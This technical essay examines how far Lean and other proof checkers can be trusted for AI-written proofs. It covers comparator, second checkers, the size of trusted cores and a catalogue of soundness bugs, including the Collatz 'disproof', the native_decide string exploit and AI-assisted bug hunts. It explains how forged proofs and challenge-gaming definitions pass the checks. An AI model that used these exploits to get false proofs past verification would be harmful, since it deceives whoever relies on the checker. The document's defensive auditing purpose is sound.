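Comparator checks a submission against the recipient's own trusted file, called the challenge file, which contains the theorem statement with "sorry" in place of a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool compares the statement and every definition it uses. Otherwise, a submitter could redefine "prime number" and prove an easier theorem that looks identical. Comparator also confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and it can replay the proof through a second checker, nanoda, as well as Lean's kernel.

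These guarantees assume that the recipient has not already compiled the submission outside the sandbox, because it could then have altered the challenge file.

Some challenges also require the submitter to supply a definition, and comparator cannot check whether that definition is fair. Suppose the challenge is to determine whether a conjecture C is true. The submitter has to define a statement called Answer, meant to be either True or False, and prove that C is equivalent to Answer. A submitter can cheat by defining Answer as C itself and proving that C is equivalent to C. This passes every check, so a person has to inspect the definition.

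The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs also uses it.

Nanoda is a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* (Bailey, 2024) announced the version for Lean 4, the current generation of Lean. This version of Nanoda lets users specify which axioms they allow. Nanoda shares no code with Lean's proof kernel, which is written in C++, so a forged proof can pass both only by exploiting a flaw they have in common or, as in the Collatz case, two separate flaws at once.

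How much a second checker adds depends on how independent it is. The checker Lean4lean is written in Lean but closely follows the official kernel's C++ code, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the same bugs. Checkers that share no code still rely on Lean's logic being sound. Developers of checkers also have little to work from except the official kernel's behaviour. Breitner, who runs the Kernel Arena at the Lean FRO, said in February 2026 that it was unclear how far a checker should copy that behaviour in unusual cases.

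The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, gives each checker 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 unusual cases for which either result is acceptable. It had five checkers in February 2026 and 36 by the end of November, some of them variants of one another. They are written in languages as varied as Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Nine of the 36 accept at least one invalid proof. One of these, rpylean, is among the fastest, so speed is a poor guide to reliability. A perfect score is only limited evidence of soundness, because the tests cover mistakes that people have thought of or found. The Collatz exploit, for example, became a test after the bug was known.

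*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduced the lake check command in October. The command, part of Lean's build tool Lake, exports a whole project and checks it again in a sandbox, using a program that contains the official proof kernel and little else. With "--paranoid", it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two checkers whose algorithms come with correctness proofs, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, where the normal version might carry on and give a wrong answer. The command makes independent checking much easier, but it has no challenge file, so a recipient still needs comparator to find out whether a stranger has proved the agreed statement.

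### Are proof objects worth their cost?

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, calls proof objects "dead weight". Milner's theorem type already ensures that every theorem has a proof, so Paulson sees no need to use memory to store the proofs. He compares storing them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. Nanoda, a second checker, had also accepted the Collatz disproof. Paulson knows of no case in which a second checker caught a soundness error that a proof kernel had missed, although de Moura reports that nanoda rejects the exploits for several bugs found later.

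Paulson also blames proof objects for large proof kernels. Lean's proof kernel has built-in support for inductive types, which define data such as lists by saying how to construct them, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Isabelle and the HOL systems derive such types from a few basic principles outside the proof kernel, where a mistake cannot make the system unsound. This is a good argument for a simpler logic but not against storing proofs, which doesn't require a large proof kernel. Necula and Lee's checker for stored proofs was five pages of C, and HOL Light keeps its small set of rules when it records its inferences.

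The theorem type is enough if the author is honest and the programming language enforces its types. Adams's forgeries in HOL Light exploited gaps in that enforcement, and replaying the recorded steps elsewhere would expose them. Paulson concedes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that a sceptic has to trust an LCF-style proof kernel, because it produces nothing another program can check. For unreviewed proofs from a language model, this is a serious disadvantage, and de Moura has the stronger case.

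Storing proofs can also save time. In Adams's test on Flyspeck, a stripped-down HOL Light replayed the recorded steps much faster than the original scripts ran, because it did not have to search for the steps again. Each person who checks the proof benefits from the recording.

Users can store proofs for some tasks and not others. A HOL Light user can work without proof objects and record the steps only for a final audit. Isabelle can also keep proof terms, but this option is normally off for large developments because the terms take up so much memory.

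### Proofs of fifty million lines

Storage has become a more pressing problem as AI systems write longer proofs. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has 2.5 million lines of source code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists Mathlib's export at 5.9 gigabytes and 112 million lines, about 45 lines for each line of source. The official proof kernel uses 34 minutes of processor time and 9.9 gigabytes of memory to check the export.

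De Moura lists several larger projects, including Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a repository of more than 50 million lines for the Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory. Some Lean users have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. The estimates below assume that export size and checking time grow in proportion to the size of the source code, which is only a rough guide.

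| Project | Lines of source | Size of export | Time for the official proof kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (measured) | 2.5 million | 5.9 GB | 34 minutes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 31 GB | 3 hours |
| Courtade–Kumar theorem | 50 million | 120 GB | 11 hours |
| Proposed libraries | 1 billion | 2.4 TB | 9 days |

Faster checkers solve part of the problem. The fastest in the Arena, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in 63 seconds of processor time. At that rate, a billion lines would take about seven hours. But nano-lean still has to read the whole export, and it uses 5 gigabytes of memory for Mathlib alone.

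De Moura therefore wants binary export formats and incremental checking. A binary format would be smaller and faster to read than text. Unlike an .olean file, it would have to be safe to read even if an attacker wrote it.

Incremental checking would avoid repeating work after a small change. When a proof cites an earlier theorem, the checker normally needs only that theorem's statement, so it could keep the results for unchanged theorems and check only the new or affected ones. Lean4checker can already check selected files and assume that the rest are correct. For an untrusted project, the checker would also need a record of which exact declarations had passed, stored where the submitted code cannot change it.

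## How small the trusted core can be

Users have to trust every rule that a checker takes as given. If someone proves a rule from simpler ones, the checker can verify that proof, and users only have to trust the simpler rules. But this makes proofs longer and checking slower, so the designers of proof-carrying code systems and proof assistants have had to decide how many rules to prove and how many to take as given.

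### An unsound rule in a Java system

SpecialJ, the Java system that Colby, Lee and Necula described in 2000, took its typing rules for Java objects as axioms. One of these axioms was wrong, and nobody noticed for more than three years, according to League's *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (2002).

A Java object contains the address of a table of its methods. To call the method toString on an object x, the compiled program looks up toString in x's table and runs it with x as the argument. SpecialJ's rules also allowed a program to look up the method in x and run it on a different object, y. Suppose x stores the address of an array, x's toString method writes 42 into that array, and y stores an ordinary integer in the same position. When run on y, the method treats the integer as an address and writes to memory there, so an attacker who chooses the integer can choose where the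 program writes.

The safety proof for such a program is valid under SpecialJ's rules, so even a checker without bugs would accept it.

### Typing rules as theorems

*A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty) proposes that the code producer prove the typing rules so that the host doesn't have to trust them. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) develops this into a design in which the host trusts only a standard logic, some axioms of arithmetic, a description of the processor and a safety policy.

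Necula's system, for example, had a rule about pairs. If x is the address of a pair whose parts have types A and B, then the word at address x has type A and the word at x + 1 has type B. Appel treats a type as a set of values and defines pairs in those terms. In simplified form, with m(x) for the word at address x, the definition is

x ∈ pair(A, B) if and only if m(x) ∈ A and m(x + 1) ∈ B.

The rule now follows from the definition. If a producer tried to add a rule that the second part is at x + 2, its proof would fail. The host doesn't have to trust the definition of a pair either, because the theorem it requires is about the program and the processor and does not mention pairs.

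In that theorem, the program is a list of numbers, exactly as the processor receives it. The description of the processor specifies which instruction each number stands for and what the instruction does. In Appel's illustration, the instruction that adds registers j and k and puts the result in register i has the number

3·2²⁶ + i·2²¹ + j·2¹⁶ + k.

Appel encodes the instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 into register 1 as the number 203,554,819. As on Necula and Lee's abstract machine, a program is safe if it never gets stuck, but Appel writes all of this as formulas in the logic. These formulas replace the verification-condition generator, which in SpecialJ was a 23,000-line C program. A bug in that program could have led the host to check a proof of the wrong formula.

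This design also lets the host support new programming languages without adding trusted rules, because the producer can send a language's typing rules along with their proofs.

### A checker with 2,668 trusted lines

Appel, Michael and colleagues (*A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, 2003) built such a system for the Sparc processor to find out how small it could be, and counted its lines, excluding blank lines and comments.

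| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Rules of logic | 135 |
| Axioms and definitions of arithmetic | 160 |
| Which number stands for which instruction | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Parser, in C | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms, in C | 167 |
| Rest of the C program | 208 |
| **Total** | **2,668** |

The first five rows are 1,865 lines of specification, more than half of which describe what the instructions do. The 803-line C program checks proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, as Necula and Lee's checker did.

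Appel and colleagues give 36,000 trusted lines of code for SpecialJ and between 50,000 and 200,000 for various Java virtual machines. Wu and colleagues give only about 26,000 for Necula's checker, probably because they leave out the run-time system. The comparison also favours the Princeton checker because the Java systems ran complete programs, whereas the proof in the 2003 test established only lemmas for later use in safety proofs.

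To keep the checker small, Appel and colleagues rewrote the specification by hand. The original left out details a reader can infer. A program to fill them in would have added about 5,000 trusted lines, and a machine-expanded specification would have had 11,000 lines. Writing out all the details by hand added only 124 lines. The team also avoided library functions, since a bug in a library could let an attacker bypass the check. The checker uses the operating system only to read its input and to quit.

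The C compiler remained a concern. Robert Pollack had argued in 1996 that a compiler bug was unlikely to make a checker accept a false proof. Appel and colleagues replied that an attacker can study the compiler, find a bug and design a proof to trigger it. Their checker compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, so a patient person could compare all of them with the C source, which nobody could do for a Java virtual machine.

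### The price in proofs

A very large untrusted part made the small trusted core possible. *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) reports that the specification and proofs had reached about 143,400 lines by 2005, and that the soundness proof was still only "nearly complete". The project ran from 1999 to 2005, and Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* lists eight doctoral theses from it and related work.

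Some of the difficulty was mathematical. If a program can change data in memory, the definition of a type has to refer to the types of other memory locations. If types were ordinary sets, their collection would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. Appel reports that this problem "had us stumped for over a year". For a related problem with recursive types, Appel and David McAllester weakened the definition. A value has a type to degree k if it behaves like a value of that type in every program that runs for fewer than k steps. Proofs can then use induction on k. This technique, now called step-indexing, is used in later tools for program verification.

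The proofs were also too large to send. A safety proof in the early prototype could be 1,000 times as large as the program. Wu and colleagues solved this by separating the proofs of the typing rules from the check of each program. They explain the method with a toy language whose only types are "even" and "odd". One typing rule is that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and its proof is

(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1).

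Once the checker has verified this proof, it can apply the rule to any number of programs without rechecking the proof. In the real system, the producer sends several hundred typing rules and their proofs once, then sends only type annotations for each program. The annotations need not be trusted, because wrong ones make the check fail.

The checker now needed an interpreter to apply the rules, which took 282 lines of C. This and other additions brought the trusted base to 3,034 lines, and the checker could now handle complete programs. Checking a program of 1,816 instructions took 2.2 seconds. An ordinary compiler took 0.49 seconds to produce the same program from source, but without a proof.

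### Inductive types: derived or built in

Designers of proof assistants can either derive inductive types, such as lists, or build them into the proof kernel. HOL Light and Isabelle derive these types and their induction rules, while Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) build them into the kernel.

Paulson prefers to derive them, citing Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". The derivation starts by turning a definition into an operation on sets. To define the even numbers, for example, let F(S) be the set that contains 0, and also n + 2 for every n in S. Enlarging S never removes anything from F(S), so F is monotone. By a general theorem, every monotone operation F has a smallest set S with F(S) = S. In this example, that set is 0, 2, 4 and so on. Induction follows because this set is the smallest. If a property holds for 0, and holds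 for n + 2 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every even number.

Suppose a user defines F(S) as the set of numbers that are not in S. A set with F(S) = S would contain each number exactly when it did not contain that number. In a system that derives its definitions, the attempt to define such a set fails because the theorem requires F to be monotone, and it is not. If the code that automates the construction did not check that F is monotone, the proof kernel would still reject the proof because that step would be missing.

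In Lean and Rocq, the proof kernel generates the induction rule from the user's description of the type, so it has to recognise bad descriptions itself. Take a type Bad with a single constructor, mk, which turns any function from Bad to False into a value of Bad. If the kernel accepted this type, a forger could prove False in three steps:

1. Every value of Bad has the form mk g, where g is a function from Bad to False. Let f be the function that takes mk g and returns g (mk g), which is a proof of False.
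2. Since f is itself a function from Bad to False, mk f is a value of Bad.
3. Applying f to mk f gives a proof of False.

The Lean and Rocq kernels restrict where a type may appear in the arguments of its own constructors, because without this restriction some type definitions would make the logic inconsistent. Anyone who relies on either kernel has to trust the code for this check and for several others.

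Recursive functions raise the same issue. To derive one, the proof assistant uses induction on an ordering with no infinite descending chains to prove that the function exists. Paulson, who has worked on such derivations since the 1980s, calls this "particularly tedious". Rocq's proof kernel instead accepts recursive functions directly and has to check that they terminate. Paulson attributes several soundness bugs in Rocq to how it handles pattern matching in these functions. Lean takes a middle course, in which the proof kernel provides one basic form of recursion for each inductive type and the elaborator translates most other recursive functions into that form.

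Designers also have good reasons to build these features in. Paulson is unsure why type theories cannot derive them, but Rocq's history partly explains it. In the calculus from which Rocq developed, users could represent numbers as functions but could not prove the induction rule for them, so the designers added inductive types as a primitive.

Another reason is computation. Lean's kernel calculates both sides of an equation itself, so a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 needs only one step, and such proofs stay that short even when the calculation takes thousands of steps. In HOL Light, each step of the calculation is an inference, and a stored proof has to contain them all. A commenter on Hacker News adds that Rocq and Lean users want proofs to contain executable code, often from the program they are verifying. Built-in recursion lets them run a definition as a program and also prove things about it.

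For a recipient of untrusted proofs, Paulson's argument is stronger. The proof assistant's developers have to do the work of deriving a feature only once, while a mistake in a built-in feature can affect everyone who relies on the checker. But a proof that consists mostly of calculation may be impractical to check without built-in computation.

### How large the checkers are

*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts HOL Light's proof kernel at around 400 lines. A participant in the Agda mailing list's *Small Kernel* (2019) roughly estimates Rocq's at more than 10,000. Appel and colleagues collected the sizes of three older checkers for HOL's logic. The table compares those sizes with the two kernels above and with Appel and colleagues' own checker.

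| Checker | Lines of code | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison's HOL Light, 2016 version | 396 (OCaml) | The proof kernel, without 128 blank lines and 148 lines of comments |
| Wright's checker for HOL proofs, 1994 | about 530 (ML) | The core, without the parser |
| Harrison and Slind's reference version of HOL, 1994 | about 750 (ML) | The proof kernel, without the parser |
| Princeton checker, 2003 | 803 (C) | The whole program, but not the 1,865 lines of specification |
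| Wong's checker for HOL proofs, 1995 | 10,917 (ML) | A core of 5,715 lines, a parser of 2,297 and other modules |
| Rocq, 2019 | more than 10,000 (OCaml) | The proof kernel |

Rocq's proof kernel is at least 25 times as long as HOL Light's. This fits Paulson's argument, although Rocq's kernel also contains code for speed. Designing for speed can make a core much longer even when the logic is the same. Wong's core is more than ten times as long as Wright's, and Appel and colleagues describe Wong's checker as the more efficient of the two.

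### Arithmetic

The first reason to enlarge a checker is often the need to calculate with large numbers. A logic can define each number as the successor of the one before it, starting from 0, so that 5 is written S(S(S(S(S(0))))). This is simple, but a 32-bit machine instruction written this way could have billions of symbols. Binary notation needs only about 32, but Appel and colleagues still considered that too many because their proofs mention machine instructions constantly.

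They therefore added 32-bit numbers to the checker, with three operations. The checker accepts "456 + 25 = 481" after doing the sum itself. Listing every such fact as an axiom would have produced the same logic but taken millions of lines, while the new code took 55. Twelf, the larger system in which they developed their proofs, had a more general arithmetic extension, but its support for fractions alone took 1,950 lines.

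Lean's proof kernel has a similar shortcut. Under Lean's definition of addition, adding a million to a number takes a million steps. The kernel instead stores the numbers in binary and passes them to GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Users have to trust the library and trust that each shortcut gives the same result as the definition it replaces.

### Compiled evaluation

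Lean offers a much larger shortcut, called native_decide. Running a program can settle many statements, such as whether a certain large number is prime. With Lean's ordinary decide tactic, the proof kernel evaluates the program step by step, following its logical definition. With native_decide, Lean compiles the program to machine code and runs it. If the result is "true", Lean adds that result as an axiom.

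Lean's `native_decide` tactic proves a statement by running compiled code. This is far faster than evaluating the statement in the proof kernel, but the kernel accepts the result as an axiom without checking the calculation. The trusted computing base then also includes the compiler, the runtime system, and any hand-written code that Lean runs in place of a logical definition. If the compiled program and the definition ever disagree, a user can prove a contradiction.

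In September 2026, a security company found such a disagreement. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. The function takes a string and two positions, and returns the text between them. Trail of Bits asked for a slice one byte long at an enormously large position, far beyond the end of the string:

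1. Under the logical definition, there is nothing at that position, so the result is the empty string. Lean's ordinary evaluation proves this.
2. The compiled code returned the whole original string, "a truly marvelous proof". With native_decide, Lean accepted this as the result.
3. The two results together imply that the empty string equals a non-empty one, which is false. Fermat's Last Theorem follows, as does every other statement.

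Lean's editor showed the check marks of a correct proof. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining difference between the code and the definition five days after it.

Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a bug in the proof kernel. The kernel derived a false conclusion from a false axiom, as any sound checker would. The axiom also appeared in the theorem's list of axioms, next to Lean's three standard ones, so a recipient who followed Lean's advice would have rejected the proof.

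Lean's approach resembles that of Wu and colleagues, who also ran a program instead of checking every step of a proof. They required a proof that the program's rules were sound, and ran the program on a 282-line interpreter. They chose this interpreter over SICStus Prolog, a commercial system that ran their largest example about five times as fast, because SICStus would have added its compiler and interpreter to the trusted base.

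### What a line count measures

Appel and colleagues call the number of lines of code "a crude quantitative measure" of the effort it takes to read and understand a program. The measure is most useful when programs differ greatly in size. One person can read HOL Light's proof kernel in an afternoon, but not a Java virtual machine of 100,000 lines.

Smaller differences in line counts are less meaningful, partly because the programs are written in different languages. Appel and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that ML code for this kind of task is about half as long as C code. The counts also differ in which parts of a system they include. The figure for HOL Light leaves out the OCaml compiler and the code that displays theorems, although Adams's attacks exploited features of the language and the display. Agda, another proof assistant based on type theory, has almost no clear boundary around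 its core. Jesper Cockx, one of its developers, explained in the Agda mailing list discussion that most of the core has no separate type checker and is mixed with the code that processes users' input.

Dvořák (2025) had told people for years that Lean has a small core, but could not say how many lines it has. *Trusted codebase size* proposes leaving native_decide out of the count but including the code that makes its axiom appear in the list of axioms, since a bug there could hide the axiom. The count would also exclude the editor extension, although a bug in it could also mislead people.

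The number of lines in a checker does not predict the number of bugs. Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a 5,000-line checker would have one or two, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker for eBPF, which is about that size.

A specification has to be checked differently from code. A reader can look for mistakes in the Princeton checker's C program by comparing it with a published algorithm or by running the same proofs through Twelf. The 1,465 lines that describe Sparc instructions have to match a physical processor, so Appel and colleagues suggest turning them into a simulator and comparing its results with those of a real machine.

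## Cases in which proof checkers accepted false theorems

Soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle, Lean, Rocq and several of the HOL systems. In some cases the logic was inconsistent, so even a checker that implemented it correctly would have accepted the false theorem. In others the code left out a check, two features conflicted, or the runtime gave a wrong result.

The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs found since version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, lists 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones and one that is probably harmless. Universe levels, in the second row of the table, are ranks that Coq gives to types so that no type can contain itself.

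| Part of Coq | Fixed bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation with expressions | 19 | A fast evaluator confused constructors in types with more than 256 of them |
| Universe levels | 7 | A simplification turned the level Set + 2 into Set + 1 |
| Basic typing rules | 6 | The check on recursive functions left out an adjustment to variable numbers |
| Conflicts with library axioms | 6 | An axiom misdescribed how floating-point numbers compare |
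| Modules | 5 | Compiled files left out some constraints between levels |
| Built-in access to fields | 3 | The check on recursive functions ignored extra arguments |
| Other | 3 | The checker for compiled files did not fully check the data it loaded |

### Faults in the logic

The first versions of HOL could accept false theorems because of a fault in the rule for definitions with type variables. Coq has had several such faults, usually because a library axiom contradicted a rule of the logic.

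In June 2002, Coq's library of real numbers gained axioms that were inconsistent with "impredicative Set", a rule that let the definition of a data type refer to all data types, including the one being defined. Hugo Herbelin and Benjamin Werner found the conflict, and in October 2004 the developers dropped the rule.

A much longer-lasting conflict involved Coq's guard condition, which allows a recursive function only if each recursive call works on a smaller part of the input. Coq needs this restriction because its proofs are programs. A function that just called itself on the same input would never return anything, so it could have any type and would count as a proof of any statement. Coq's library of sets assumed that two statements are equal if each implies the other, which is reasonable in itself but contradicted the guard condition as Coq then defined it. Schepler, Dénès and Azevedo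 de Amorim were the first to notice that the library had been inconsistent since it first appeared, in version 6.1. The developers tightened the guard condition in October 2014.

Nobody has found such a fault in Lean's logic, and there is good evidence that it has none. Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory, together with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) went further in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proving that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean's logic exactly when it has one in that set theory. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so a correct Lean checker could accept a false disproof of it only if the set theory also proved something false.

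### Features that conflict

Isabelle lets one constant have different definitions for different types. For example, the constant 0 has one definition for whole numbers and another for real numbers. Users can also define new types from existing ones, as in HOL Light. To prevent circular definitions, Isabelle checked whether a constant depended on itself through other constants, but it did not follow dependencies through types. Although each feature was safe without the other, together they allowed a user to define a type in terms of a constant and then define the constant in terms of the type.

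Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described the inconsistency in their 2015 paper *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* and proposed a check that also covers types. Isabelle adopted such a check in its 2016 release. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Tjark Weber said a more fundamental problem was that Isabelle and other proof assistants had developed in a community of people who typically act in good faith.

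In a January 2026 survey of broken proofs and soundness bugs, Paulson says that Isabelle has had more soundness bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, but still few.

Many of the bugs that let Rocq accept false theorems involve universe levels. The kernel keeps a list of constraints, such as "level u is below level v", and must reject any contradictory set. Between versions 8.4 and 8.5, the developers of Rocq, then called Coq, merged two new features, one for checking proofs in the background and one for definitions that work at many levels. When these features were combined in certain ways, Coq discarded constraints that it still needed.

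A more recent bug involved Rocq's universe check, which users can turn off inside a module and which Rocq is supposed to turn on again when the module ends. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, Rocq restored the main setting but not a second copy, which the proof kernel used. The command that displays the setting reported that the check was on when it was off. Rocq developer Gaëtan Gilbert and security researcher Jonathan Brossard share the credit for finding the bug. In August, Vasilev (2026) opened a report of the bug, *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, for the Linux distribution Fedora, which closed it in October when it released packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

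### Missing checks

Even simple operations on formulas need care. The formula "there is a y with y ≠ x" is true for every whole number x. Replacing x with y should still give a true formula, but a program that only replaces the letter produces "there is a y with y ≠ y", which is false. A correct program first renames the y already in the formula. In the 2012 discussion that Schmalz started, Adams wrote that most, perhaps all, HOL systems had at some stage had errors in operations like this.

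The guard condition is much harder to check, and Rocq's developers have had to repair the checking code several times. One fault was probably introduced in version 5.10 and lasted until 2008. Rocq (2025) announced version 9.1 in September 2025 and listed another repair, for "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies".

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin's team reported using the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and two in nanoda, the independent Lean checker, but none in Lean's official kernel.

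VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits Stérin and Brossard with finding a bug in how Rocq handles groups of functions that call one another. The proof kernel checked only each function's calls to itself to determine which arguments stay the same throughout a recursion. It missed an argument that grew when one function in the group called another.

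NVD's *CVE-2026-72705 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a similar gap. When a recursive function passed itself to an ordinary definition, Rocq unfolded the definition and found the recursive call, but it did not follow the call when the function passed itself to another recursive function. Rocq 9.2.0 fixed both bugs. The second bug needed no axioms, plugins or unsafe settings, so a recipient who used Rocq to list a theorem's assumptions would have seen nothing wrong.

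In July, Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found that Lean's proof kernel did not check "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs, for free variables. These are variables that nothing in the definition introduces. The kernel already checked ordinary definitions and theorems for them. Lean (2026) released the fix on July 22 as version 4.32.1. The bug was of little use to an attacker, because exploiting it required running a program in the same process as the proof kernel, and such a program could do damage in simpler ways. Recipients who used comparator were safe.

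### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 under a repeated rule. If the number is even, it is halved, and if it is odd, it is multiplied by 3 and then 1 is added. Starting from 6, for example, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on the soundness proof for HOL Light's kernel, published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Kumar produced it with AI assistance. The proof contained no "sorry" and used no extra axioms, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

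The fault was in how Lean handles nested inductive types, such as a type of trees in which each tree contains a list of smaller trees. The definition of "tree" then refers to itself inside "list of trees". To check such a definition, the proof kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type it generates. Some types have a phantom parameter, which none of the data in the type uses. The auxiliary type omits this parameter, so the kernel never checked the expression written for it. De Moura explains that an ill-typed expression there could lead the kernel to accept a proof of False.

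Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug. A projection is an expression that takes one field out of a structured value and names the type the value should belong to. Nanoda did not confirm that the name was correct, so it wrongly accepted the expression that Lean never examined. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and its fix came a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but the copy that accepted the Collatz proof was a week old and lacked the fix.

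Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) states that Lean, too, lacked a check on projection names. De Moura names only the unchecked arguments as the cause, though Lean's developers later added a comparison of projection names as a precaution.

Kumar thinks the two bugs were found so close together by coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

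Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to the proof kernel on July 28 and reported the bug with a much shorter example. An hour later, Lean's developers proposed a fix that type-checks the arguments before they disappear. A later change also makes sure that they behave as parameters should. Lean (2026) dates the repaired version, 4.32.2, to the same day. Five days later, Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, told a security mailing list that no stable release contained the fix, although 4.32.2 already did.

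Unlike Hulin's bug, this one affected comparator, because the false proof was still intact after Lean exported it. The public version of comparator began running nanoda by default only after the Collatz case. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the episode that "this is going to keep happening."

### The OpenAI audit

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the proof kernel for bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. By August 1 the search had led to six fixes, which The Lean Language Reference rates by their effect on soundness. Prop, in the fourth row, is Lean's type of all statements.

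| What the fix does | Soundness bug? | Did it affect comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for free variables in more places | Possibly | No |
| Checks that recursive definitions use universe levels consistently | None known | No |
| Repairs a fault in the module system | Yes | No |
| Recognises universe levels that may turn out to mean Prop | Yes | Yes |
| Simplifies universe levels further in inductive types | No | No |
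| Rejects names that clash with the proof kernel's own auxiliary types | Yes | No |

OpenAI's internal models went on to find more serious problems, which Lean (2026) describes in the notes to version 4.33.1, released on August 21.

One bug in Lean's proof kernel was in the function that decides whether an expression is a statement. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal, so the kernel must prevent data from being extracted from a proof. Otherwise, two "equal" proofs could yield different numbers. The kernel uses this function to identify statements. When the function could not determine whether an expression was a statement, it returned "no", and the kernel skipped the safeguard instead of rejecting the expression. The developers fixed the function, then found an old copy of the faulty code still in use in another file and fixed that too.

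The other problem came from a cache meant to save time. The proof kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal, and if a equalled b and b equalled c, it treated a and c as equal. This inference is mathematically valid, but the kernel's equality test is incomplete, so it sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. Whether the kernel accepted a = c could therefore depend on which comparisons it had made earlier, and other parts of the kernel relied on a consistent answer. The developers replaced the cache with one that stores only the exact pairs already compared.

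The same release also makes the proof kernel check the induction rules it generates for inductive types. Previously, the kernel added part of each rule without checking it.

De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, about the "kernel soundness bug hunt". In October, he wrote that AI agents had become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including in its proof kernel.

### Faults in the runtime

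A proof kernel that implements its logic correctly can still fail if the software that runs it has a bug. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow it. The runtime would then free an object that was still in use. The August 21 release prevents this.

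The same release requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large numbers, because earlier versions give wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. The proof kernel also no longer calculates with numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit.

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) showed that Lean's proof kernel did not check whether a number stored in memory was well formed. As a result, Lean4checker and another checking tool, SafeVerify, accepted a false proof. SafeVerify was supposed to reject unsafe definitions, but it looked for them only after an earlier step had removed them from its list. Within a day, its developer moved the check ahead of that step. Comparator did not accept the false proof, because a malformed number does not survive the export to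 text.

Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a string function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. The bug was outside the proof kernel and affected only proofs that rely on compiled evaluation.

Coq has had many similar faults. Two of its three programs for comparing expressions by evaluating them compile the expressions first to save time. One of the compilers translated the Greek letter α into a name that a user could also type, so it could treat two different objects as the same, even True and False. In versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2, multiplication was wrong on 32-bit machines, which affected every calculation with Coq's library for big numbers. The developers rated this bug critical because users could trigger it by accident.

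### Have second checkers caught anything?

Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a soundness error that a proof kernel had missed, but Coq's list includes a close one. In 2014 Enrico Tassi ran coqchk, a separate program that rechecks Coq's compiled files, on Mathematical Components, a large library of formal mathematics. This revealed that Coq was leaving some universe constraints out of its compiled files. The developers judged that a user could exploit the bug by mistake, and fixed it in four versions of Coq.

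Coq's main program had let a soundness bug through, and somebody found it by running a second checker, coqchk, on ordinary work. The entry does not mention a false theorem in the library. Paulson might object that coqchk is not truly independent, because it comes from Coq's own developers.

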